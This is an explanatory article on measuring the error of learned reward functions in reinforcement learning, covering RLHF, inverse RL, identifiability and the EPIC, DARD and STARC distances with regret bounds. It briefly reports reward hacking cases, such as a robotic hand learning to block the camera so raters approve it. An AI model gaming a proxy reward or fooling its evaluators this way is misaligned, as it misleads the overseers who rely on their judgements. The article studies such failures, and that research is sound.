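# Estimating the Error of a Learned Reward Function

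## Learned rewards and where their errors come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a number (a reward) for each, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The rule that produces those numbers is easy to write for chess, where a win can count 1 and a loss 0. Very few people could write a rule that scores how well a car is driven or how helpful an answer to a medical question is. Engineers therefore often have an algorithm infer the rule from human choices, ratings or demonstrations, and then train the system on the inferred rule.

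The inferred rule is the *learned reward*, or proxy reward. The *true reward* is the rule that would express what people intended, and usually nobody has written it down. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes training on a reward learned from people's judgements (RLHF) as the central method for finetuning leading language models, so the difference between the two rewards matters a good deal.

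### States, policies, return and regret

Suppose a robot cleans the kitchen and hallway of a flat. Its *state* is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, which here is where the robot stands and which rooms are dirty. Its *actions* are to clean the kitchen, clean the hallway, or stay on the charging dock. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The owner values a clean kitchen at 10 and a clean hallway at 4, and cleaning a room twice earns nothing extra.

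Rewards count for less the later they come. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its face value and a reward two steps away for 81%. The *return* of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted sum that it can expect to collect:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Cleaning the kitchen first gives 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6. Cleaning the hallway first gives 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13. Staying on the dock forever gives 0.

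If the learned reward has the two values swapped, the best policy under it starts with the hallway, and the owner loses 13.6 − 13 = 0.6. This loss of true return is the *regret*. Dividing it by the difference in true return between the best and worst policies gives the normalised regret, here 0.6/13.6, or about 4%. A learned reward of 20 and 8 would be much further from the owner's numbers but cause no regret, because it leads to the same behaviour as the true reward. Subtracting one table of rewards from the other is therefore a poor measure of error, so researchers have built reward distances that ignore these harmless differences.

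The *occupancy measure* $\eta^\pi$ lists how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. For the kitchen-first policy, the two entries that matter are 1 for cleaning the dirty kitchen and 0.9 for cleaning the dirty hallway. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that return is the dot product of this list with the list of rewards, $J(\pi) = \eta^\pi \cdot R$. If the learned reward is $\hat R$, the predicted return of a policy is therefore off by $\eta^\pi \cdot (\hat R - R)$. An error in the hallway's reward has no effect on the predicted return of a policy that never goes there, but it accumulates if a policy keeps returning.

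Training changes which states a policy visits, so a learned reward can look accurate at the start and fail later. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to a school exam, where marks track knowledge reasonably well until students have a strong enough reason to cheat. Past some point, further training on the learned reward can lower the true return. Researchers call this overoptimisation or Goodharting.

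A chatbot fits a simpler version of the same scheme. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the prompt $x$ as the state and the whole response $y$ as the action. Many methods also treat prompts as independent, which leaves no later state to plan for and nothing to discount. The return is then just the reward $r(x,y)$, averaged over prompts and the policy's responses. Regret is the gap in true reward between the best available responses and the policy's.

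### Learning a reward from comparisons

The most common kind of feedback in RLHF is a choice between two outputs. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A person asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The person preferred the answer from another model, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and recommended checking a current source.

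To turn such choices into a reward, the algorithm needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It makes the chance of preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ a logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

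If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. This is similar to Elo ratings in chess, where a gap in points predicts how often one player beats the other.

Given $n$ comparisons, the algorithm picks the reward function under which the recorded choices were most probable. That means maximising the average log-likelihood:

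$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

For language models, $r$ is typically a pretrained network with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a given prompt doesn't change the likelihood. It doesn't change the ranking of policies either.

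The method also works where behaviour unfolds over time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and put the summed reward of each clip into the Bradley–Terry formula. The plain formula predicts that a person facing a reward difference of 10 picks the worse clip about once in 22,000 tries. People make mistakes more often than that, and a single misclick could distort the whole fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore changed the formula to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

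### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Sometimes it is easier to watch a person do the task. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers from the person's behaviour a reward that would explain it. The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans* uses driving as its example. An engineer records human drivers and has an algorithm estimate the reward's weights, instead of listing every rule of the road and deciding exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign.

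Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out the basic mathematics in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose the expert takes action $a_1$ in every state. Let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$, and let $R$ list the reward of each state. The expert's behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

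$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

The factor $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the return from each state if the expert keeps following its policy. The inequality therefore requires that one step of $a_1$ lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as one step of any other action. Many reward functions satisfy it, including the one that is zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. Ng and Russell chose among them with rules of thumb, such as preferring rewards that most clearly separate the expert's policy from the alternatives.

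People also make mistakes, so later algorithms mostly replace perfect optimality with a noisy version. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, a person in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^\star(s,a))$, where $Q^\star(s,a)$ is the return from taking $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. With $\beta = 1$, the robot's owner would start with the kitchen rather than the hallway at odds of $e^{0.6}$, about 1.8 to 1. With only two options and a single step, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Both ways of learning a reward therefore assume much the same thing about people, that they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

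How much an error in a learned reward matters depends on what the reward is used for. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert under the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. That is good enough for copying an expert, but not when engineers want a system to do better than the expert or to act somewhere the expert never went.

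### Three sources of error

A learned reward can be wrong because there is too little data. Suppose twenty people compare two answers and fourteen prefer the first. The best Bradley–Terry estimate of the reward difference is 0.85, but a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.8, so it is still unclear which answer has the higher reward.

With 2,000 people and the same split, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.75 to 0.94. Real labels are noisy enough for this to matter. In reports collected by Casper and colleagues, annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. However, collecting more comparisons does not help if they come from the wrong situations. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward for the game Pong only on comparisons gathered early in training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and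 played endless identical volleys. The early clips had poor *coverage*, meaning that they left out much of what the later policy would do.

**Ambiguity.** The robot's owner always cleans the kitchen before the hallway. If the algorithm assumes that she acts optimally, values of 10 for the kitchen and 4 for the hallway explain her choice just as well as values of 5 and 4.9, no matter how many times she repeats it.

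This is harmless in her flat, since both pairs of values lead to the same order of work. But in a house where the robot's battery lasts for either one kitchen or two hallways, the two pairs lead to different choices. Values of 10 and 4 favour the kitchen, by 10 to 7.6, while values of 5 and 4.9 favour the hallways, by 9.3 to 5. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. This is called *partial identifiability*. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for when the ambiguity is tolerable. Even with unlimited data, an algorithm may settle on any reward that would have produced the same data as the true one. The ambiguity is tolerable for a given purpose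 if all of those rewards lead to the same result for that purpose.

A learned reward can be wrong because the algorithm uses a wrong model of the human. For example, if someone never cleans behind her sofa because she forgets the space is there, an algorithm that assumes she acts on everything she values will infer that she places no value on cleaning it. More recordings of her will only reinforce the error.

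Researchers call this *misspecification*, and it also affects comparisons. Casper and colleagues imagine a rater who always scores outputs of type A at 1. The rater scores type B, which is worth 10, at 10 in the 40% of cases where they recognise its merit and at 0 in the rest. The rater therefore prefers A in 60% of comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry fit places A above B by about 0.4, even though the rater's own scores for B average 4. The assumed treatment of time can also be wrong. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, as in the return formula above, but Skalse and Abate cite a large behavioural literature in which hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at first and then flat, describes people better.

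In practice the three sources of error mix, and an engineer looking at a bad policy may not be able to tell which one caused it. Distinguishing them is still useful because only error from the first shrinks reliably with more data of the same kind.

### Why the true reward cannot be looked up

If the model of the human is wrong, learning it from the data along with the reward does not solve the problem, because behaviour alone cannot determine both. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour, so that the observed policy is $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. For example, an owner who likes clean kitchens and plans well behaves exactly like an owner who hates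 them and always picks what is worst for herself, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. The proof does not make reward learning hopeless, but ruling out the second owner, whom nobody believes in, requires an assumption about people that is not in the recordings.

Testing a learned reward on comparisons held back from training measures how well it predicts the same kind of rater on the same kind of material. The result is useful evidence about whether there was enough data, but almost no evidence about ambiguity or mistakes that the raters share. Casper and colleagues point out that engineers mostly learn a reward because they do not have the true one, so they cannot evaluate the learned reward directly. Instead, they usually train a policy on it and ask people whether they like the results. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so errors in one tend to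 appear in the other. In one case that Casper and colleagues describe, raters judged a robotic hand from flat images. The hand learned to move into the line of sight between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object. The raters could not tell the difference, so they would also have approved the finished policy.

Any estimate of the error therefore needs either assumptions about how the data arose or a judge more trusted than the original raters. Theorems bound the error under an explicit model of the human and of the data collection, and the bound holds only as far as the model does. The learner's own uncertainty is easier to obtain. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different resamples of the comparisons and treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. They called this a crude approximation, and all of the models made the same assumptions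 about the human, so they could agree and still be wrong. Expert checks provide a more trusted judge, but they are expensive, and there may be no such judge for tasks that nobody can assess well.

Researchers can also measure the error directly in experiments where they chose the true reward. Christiano and colleagues did this with Atari games, using the game's score both to pick the better clip in each comparison and to evaluate the trained agent. However, a simulated rater never gets distracted or misreads a clip, as a person might. On most of the games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as those trained on simulated labels or slightly worse, and often matched agents trained on 40% fewer simulated labels. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

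## Measuring the distance between two known reward functions

When researchers wrote an experiment's true reward themselves, they can compare it directly with the learned one. Simply subtracting one from the other is unreliable, as the kitchen example showed. Multiplying the owner's values of 10 and 4 by 10 moves them about 97 away in straight-line ($L_2$) distance without changing how they rank policies. A small distance between rewards that rank policies differently is more dangerous. If the owner's values are shrunk to 0.1 and 0.04, they are only about 0.2 away from −0.1 and −0.04, but the two sets rank policies in exactly the opposite order, and a robot trained on the negative values would never leave its dock.

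Researchers more often train a policy on the learned reward and score that policy under the true one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and points out that it can make a good reward look bad, if the training algorithm fails to optimise it, or a bad reward look good. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A and appears perfect, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. A useful distance should therefore compare how the two rewards rank all policies, not just which policy they rank first.

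### When two rewards rank all policies alike

Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching state $s'$. Three changes to $R$ preserve the ranking of policies.

*Potential shaping* gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose being in the kitchen has a potential of 5 and being anywhere else has a potential of 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot gains 4.5 for entering the kitchen, loses 0.5 for each further step it stays there, and loses 5 for leaving. If it leaves straight away, the penalty of 5 comes one step later and is discounted to 4.5, which cancels the bonus. Longer visits cancel as well. Over a whole run, shaping changes the return by exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, which the policy does not affect.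 Engineers often add shaping because small rewards for progress make training easier.

*S′-redistribution* changes how the reward depends on the outcome of an action while keeping its average over outcomes the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}[R'(s,a,S')] = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}[R(s,a,S')].$$

Here $\tau(s,a)$ gives the probabilities of the next state. If cleaning the kitchen succeeds 80% of the time, a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure has the same expected value as a flat 8 for trying. The definition also covers outcomes that cannot happen. The reward for teleporting from the kitchen to the hallway could be a million or minus a million without changing any policy's return.

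*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive constant.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in an environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. But the result applies to one fixed environment. If the robot's brush wears out and cleaning succeeds only half the time, the reward of 10 or 0 averages 5, while the flat reward is still worth 8. Gleave and colleagues want a comparison that stays valid under such changes, so they count only shaping and scaling as harmless.

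A distance that ignores harmless differences is a *pseudometric*. Like ordinary distance, it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it can be zero for two functions that are not identical. If querying the true reward takes a lot of resources, researchers can build one stand-in within a distance $\epsilon$ of it and compare every learned reward with the stand-in. By the triangle inequality, each measured distance is then off by at most $\epsilon$.

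### EPIC and DARD

The main distances are all computed by rewriting each reward in a standard form (canonicalisation), removing its scale (normalisation), and measuring how far apart the results are.

Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its canonical form is

$$C_{\text{EPIC}}(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

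where $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states and $A$ is a random action, from distributions that the researcher chooses. To see why this removes shaping, raise the potential of $s$ by 1. The reward $R(s,a,s')$ falls by 1, but so does the average reward for leaving $s$, which the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. The term $\gamma R(s',A,S')$ does the same job for the potential of $s'$, and the last term removes any constant.

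The remaining two steps happen together. EPIC takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a *coverage distribution*, which sets how often each transition $(s,a,s')$ enters the comparison, and converts it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Correlation does not depend on scale, so multiplying a reward by 10 does not change the distance. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

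The random states in EPIC's formula are independent, so many of the pairs $(s,s')$ are impossible moves. This does no harm if someone wrote the reward by hand to cover every case, but a learned reward is a neural network trained only on possible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, for which the network's output is likely to be arbitrary. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) criticizes EPIC for the same reason.

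Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), replaces most of the impossible moves with ones that the environment could produce:

$$C_{\text{DARD}}(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Now $S'$ is a state that the environment could reach from $s$ in one step, and $S''$ is one that it could reach from $s'$. The last term still contains some impossible moves, because it pairs $S'$ with a state reached from $s'$, but both states are near the original transition. DARD then uses the same correlation formula as EPIC. The drawback is that the researcher needs a model of how the environment behaves.

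### STARC and the projected angle

Both formulas remove potential shaping, but neither fully removes S′-redistribution. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a whole family of distances that remove both. A STARC metric (for STAndardised Reward Comparison) has three parts: a linear canonicalisation function $c$, a norm $n$ that measures the size of a reward, and a metric $m$ that behaves like a norm up to constant factors. The distance is

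$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\; \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right),$$

except that a canonical reward of zero everywhere stays as it is. Two rewards must have the same canonical form exactly when they differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution.

The most practical choice of $c$ is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. The researcher fixes any policy $\pi$, such as one that acts at random, and works out $V^\pi(s)$, the return that $\pi$ collects from state $s$ under the reward in question. Then

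$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

This is the change in return from taking action $a$ once and then following $\pi$, instead of following $\pi$ from the start. Averaging over $S'$ removes the effect of S′-redistribution. Shaping cancels because it lowers $V^\pi(s)$ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. VAL is also usable in large environments because it needs only the ability to sample from the environment, not an explicit formula for $\tau$.

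A different choice of $c$ has a clearer geometric meaning. Return is the dot product of the reward with a policy's occupancy measure, here listing how often the policy makes each transition. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, the reward table has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 entries. Yet occupancy measures can vary in only 32 × 3 = 96 independent directions, because each state must be entered as often as it is left, after allowing for discounting and the start, and no policy controls the outcome probabilities. The other 4,000 dimensions of the reward add the same amount to every policy's return. Projecting the reward onto the 96 directions that matter removes them. If $M$ is that projection, the *projected angle* $\theta$ between two rewards satisfies

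$$\cos\theta = \frac{MR_1 \cdot MR_2}{\lVert MR_1\rVert\,\lVert MR_2\rVert}.$$

An angle of 0° means the rewards rank all policies the same way, and 180° means they rank them in reverse order. Skalse and colleagues show that every STARC metric agrees with this angle up to constant factors. Karwowski and colleagues use the same angle to decide when an optimiser should stop.

If both canonical rewards average zero over the coverage distribution, their correlation $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them, with each transition weighted by its probability. Substituting $\rho = \cos\theta$ into the EPIC formula gives a distance of $\sin(\theta/2)$. Here $\theta$ is the angle between EPIC's own canonical forms, which equals the projected angle only if the leftover S′-redistribution has no effect and both angles weight transitions the same way.

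### An example with three actions

A chatbot has three possible responses to a prompt. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and their learned rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The learned reward ranks the mediocre response first and the best second.

With a single state and uniform weights, canonicalising means subtracting the average over responses, which is already zero for both rewards. Each reward has length $\sqrt{1+1} = \sqrt 2$. Their dot product is $1\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 1 + (-1)(-1) = 1$, so the correlation is $1/(\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2) = 0.5$ and the angle is 60°. The Pearson distance is $\sqrt{(1-0.5)/2} = 0.5$. A STARC metric that uses the $L_2$ norm for both normalisation and distance gives 1, twice as much, because the Pearson distance is half the $L_2$ distance between the normalised rewards.

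A policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the second response, which has a true reward of 0, when the best available is 1. The true reward ranges over 2 from best to worst, so the normalised regret is also 0.5.

That match between distance and regret is a coincidence. Suppose the learned rewards were 1, −1 and 0 instead. The correlation with the true reward is still 0.5, the angle 60° and the distance 0.5. But the learned reward now ranks the first response highest, as the true reward does, so the fully optimised policy has zero regret. An engineer therefore can't use the distance to predict the trained policy's regret, only to put an upper bound on it.

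### Upper and lower bounds on regret

To make this precise, Skalse and colleagues look at the worst case over all pairs of policies. Let $R_1$ be the true reward and $R_2$ the learned one, with returns $J_1$ and $J_2$. Suppose training moves the system from a policy $\pi_1$ to some policy $\pi_2$ that is at least as good under the learned reward. The largest possible loss of true return, as a share of the full range, is

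$$W(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{\Delta_1}\,\max_{(\pi_1,\pi_2)} \big[J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\big],$$

where $\Delta_1$ is the gap in true return between the best and the worst policy, and the maximum runs over all pairs in which $\pi_2$ does at least as well as $\pi_1$ under the learned reward.

In the three-response example, a policy that always gives the first response has a learned return of 0 and a true return of 1. A policy that flips a coin between the second and third responses also has a learned return of 0, but its true return is −0.5. Moving from the first policy to the second loses 1.5 of true return out of a range of 2, so $W = 0.75$. For the alternative learned reward of 1, −1 and 0, $W$ is also 0.75, because moving from an even mix of the first two responses to the third loses the same 1.5, even though fully optimising this reward would have caused no loss.

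A distance $d$ is *sound* if there is a constant $U$ such that $W \le U\,d$ for every pair of rewards, and *complete* if there is a positive constant $L$ such that $W \ge L\,d$ for every pair. (If the true reward gives every policy the same return, the fraction is undefined, and the formal definitions treat that case separately.) Soundness means that a small distance rules out a large loss. Without completeness, the distance could be large for two rewards that are practically interchangeable.

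Every STARC metric has both properties. The proof of soundness starts with two rewards that differ by at most $\delta$ on every transition. The returns of any policy under these rewards then differ by at most $\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \delta/(1-\gamma)$. If $\pi_2$ has at least as high a learned return as $\pi_1$, its true return can be lower by at most twice that amount, since the error could raise the learned return of $\pi_2$ and lower that of $\pi_1$. Canonicalising shifts all returns equally, so the argument also applies to the standardised rewards, and undoing the normalisation gives the bound on $W$.

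Completeness follows from the geometry. The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid shape with flat faces, which contains a small ball. If the two rewards point in different directions, there is a line across the ball along which the learned return stays constant but the true return changes by an amount proportional to the sine of the projected angle. The two ends of that line correspond to policies with the same learned return, although one has a lower true return.

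Any two distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ with both properties are therefore equivalent up to constants. Completeness of $d_1$ gives $L_1 d_1 \le W$ and soundness of $d_2$ gives $W \le U_2 d_2$, so $d_1 \le (U_2/L_1)\,d_2$. Swapping $d_1$ and $d_2$ gives the reverse bound. Skalse and colleagues conclude that STARC is essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between rewards.

This seems right for proving theorems. If a learning algorithm drives one STARC distance to zero as the data grow, it drives all of them to zero, and the worst-case regret as well. But a single distance of 0.1 is much harder to interpret, because the constants depend on the environment and on the choice of $c$, $n$ and $m$, and the theorems establish only that they exist. If $U_2/L_1$ is 1,000, a distance of 0.001 on one measure can be a distance of 1 on another.

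The proof gives a value for $U$ in one convenient case, where each reward is normalised so that the best and worst policies differ by 1 in return, and the distance is the largest single difference between the canonical rewards. Then $U = 2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 40 for $\gamma = 0.95$ and 200 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Normalised regret can never exceed 1, so at $\gamma = 0.95$ the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below 0.025. Distances this small can occur because the normalisation also makes the individual rewards small, but the bound is still far from a precise estimate.

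Gleave and colleagues prove a bound for EPIC with explicit constants. It covers only the policies $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ that are optimal under the two rewards:

$$J_1(\pi_1^*) - J_1(\pi_2^*) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2).$$

$K$ measures how badly the coverage distribution underrepresents the transitions that those policies make. If every transition has equal weight, $K$ can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. With 32 states, 4 actions and $\gamma = 0.95$, the factor can be as large as 16 × 4,096 × 20, or about 1.3 million. A coverage distribution closer to the optimal policies' transitions would make $K$ much smaller.

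### How well the distances predict regret

Since the proven constants are so loose, it matters how the distances perform in practice. Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures, made by combining different canonicalisations, norms and metrics, on randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and $\gamma = 0.95$. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. Two random rewards in such a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the team also generated intermediate rewards between each random pair to cover the range from very similar to very different.

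With the $L_2$ norm throughout, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with VAL. Part of STARC's lead comes from the choice of norm, as these selected results show:

| Canonicalisation | $L_2$ for both steps | $L_2$ for both steps, weighted by transition probability | $L_1$ to normalise, weighted $L_1$ for distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.515 |
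| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.819 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.861 |
| STARC (VAL) | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

Weighting by transition probability in the last two steps gives impossible moves no weight and closes more than half of the gap between EPIC and STARC. It makes no difference to VAL with $L_2$ norms because VAL has already averaged over next states. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a version of VAL that skips the averaging and uses weighted distances instead, which is not a STARC metric. Still, VAL was much less sensitive to a poor choice of norms. One combination lowered EPIC's correlation to 0.052, while no normalised version of VAL fell below 0.707.

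That spread from 0.707 to 0.873 among STARC metrics also shows how much metrics that are "equivalent up to constants" can differ. Skalse and colleagues computed the optimal policy for each reward, measured its normalised regret under the other reward, and averaged the two results, rather than using the worst-case quantity $W$. The experiment therefore gives evidence about typical losses after full optimisation in small random environments, but it doesn't test the theorems directly.

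Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on rewards that an algorithm had actually learned. In their PointMaze task, a simulated point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in four ways from synthetic data based on a known true reward, and then trained new policies on each:

| How the reward was learned | EPIC distance from the true reward | True return in the original maze | True return with the wall moved |
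|---|---|---|---|
| (True reward itself) | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.04 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons of trajectories | 0.07 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distances in the table use transitions from a policy that acts at random in the original maze, and they separated the good rewards from the bad ones even for the maze with the moved wall. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two good rewards and two bad ones. Among the good ones, the distance did not predict how the policies ranked in the new maze, where the policy trained on comparisons did better than the policy trained on the true reward. Distance and regret moved closely together while the rewards were being learned.

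The adversarial method trains a policy alongside each reward. These policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, so an engineer who judged the rewards by them would have approved both. The rewards failed only when Gleave and colleagues used them to train new policies from scratch, which visited different transitions during training.

Gleave and colleagues also built a reward, called "Mirage", to defeat their own method. It is identical to the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Policies trained on Mirage had a true return of about −30, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on transitions from random behaviour and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, because neither visits the spot often. The distance rose to 0.40 on transitions from a mixture of the two behaviours. A small distance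 on the wrong coverage distribution is therefore not evidence that a reward is safe, and the same limitation applies to any test based only on a reward's outputs.

Wulfe and colleagues found that impossible moves can cause the opposite failure, in which EPIC gives a large distance to a reward that produces good policies. In their Bouncing Balls task, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls. A reward learned by regression produced policies as good as those from a shaped version of the true reward, yet on random behaviour its distance from the true reward was 0.69 under EPIC and 0.03 under DARD. They had deliberately given this network an input that behaves badly on impossible moves, so the gap is not typical. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, they used ordinary inputs. EPIC put a reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true reward than one learned by regression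 (0.165 against 0.182), although the reward learned from comparisons led to a return of 33 and the other to a return of 82. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.064 and 0.050 differed little given the large difference in return. DARD also works poorly when all the moves available at one moment have nearly the same reward, as in robotics with short time steps, because noise in the learned reward then dominates.

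### Should the distance depend on the environment?

EPIC is designed to ignore how the environment behaves, because the system may later run in a different one. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with two rewards for crossing a three-by-three grid, one of which includes a penalty of 4 for falling off a cliff. If every move goes as intended, both rewards have the same optimal policies, and the rollout method would find no difference. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for the cliff reward takes a detour. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27 in both cases.

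Skalse and colleagues object that, because of this independence, EPIC gives no guarantee on normalised regret. For example, two rewards can be tiny and exactly opposite on every move that can happen, but share the same large reward on moves that cannot. The shared part dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance can be arbitrarily close to zero even though the two rewards rank policies in reverse order. This does not contradict EPIC's bound, which is proportional to the size of the true reward, $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$, including its values on impossible moves. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should be compared with what a policy could have gained or lost. This seems right, because a bound that grows with the reward on impossible moves is no use to an engineer.

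Nobody had proved a regret bound for DARD when Skalse and colleagues wrote, and they describe an environment in which it is not complete. The environment has three states that follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards that are zero on every possible move are equivalent there, but DARD can give them a positive distance if they differ on impossible moves.

In reply to EPIC's main argument, Skalse and colleagues say that anyone who cares about a new environment can compute the STARC distance with that environment's dynamics. If those dynamics are unknown, however, no distance can do everything that STARC does. Gleave and colleagues point out that in an environment where the next state is random regardless of the agent's action, all policies have the same return if rewards depend only on states, so regret is always zero. A distance that is positive for even one pair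 of such rewards therefore cannot give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment. STARC gives the stronger guarantee for a fixed and well-understood environment. EPIC is more suitable for a reward that others will reuse in unknown settings, provided that the reward's values on impossible moves are meaningful.

### How much should each transition count?

The basic projected angle gives every combination of state and action equal weight. When Karwowski and colleagues presented results that rely on this angle, some readers objected that equal weights are unnatural, because almost any realistic policy spends its time in a small part of the state space. Two rewards could have a small angle because they agree on many states that rarely occur, and still disagree on the few that matter. One critic added that the familiar failures of proxies do not look like small angles. The bounty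 that colonial officials in India paid for dead snakes tracked what they wanted until people began to farm snakes, and then stopped tracking it even approximately.

One of the researchers replied that equal weights follow from the mathematics and have a sensible interpretation. With equal weights, the angle is small only if the two rewards agree across most states and actions, including those that the current policy never visits, so a small angle gives some indication of how well the learned reward generalises. On this view, the snake bounty was never close to the true reward and only looked close on the behaviour that people had seen so far. The researcher conceded that the angle is hard to estimate and will often differ from how similar two rewards appear in practice.

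The reply deals with the snakes better than with the rarely visited states. Averaging over everything guards against a proxy that is wrong in many unfamiliar situations, but a proxy like Mirage, which is wrong in one small region that an optimiser will seek out, can still have a small angle. The soundness theorem covers this case because $U$ is large enough to allow for it, which is one reason the guaranteed bounds are so loose.

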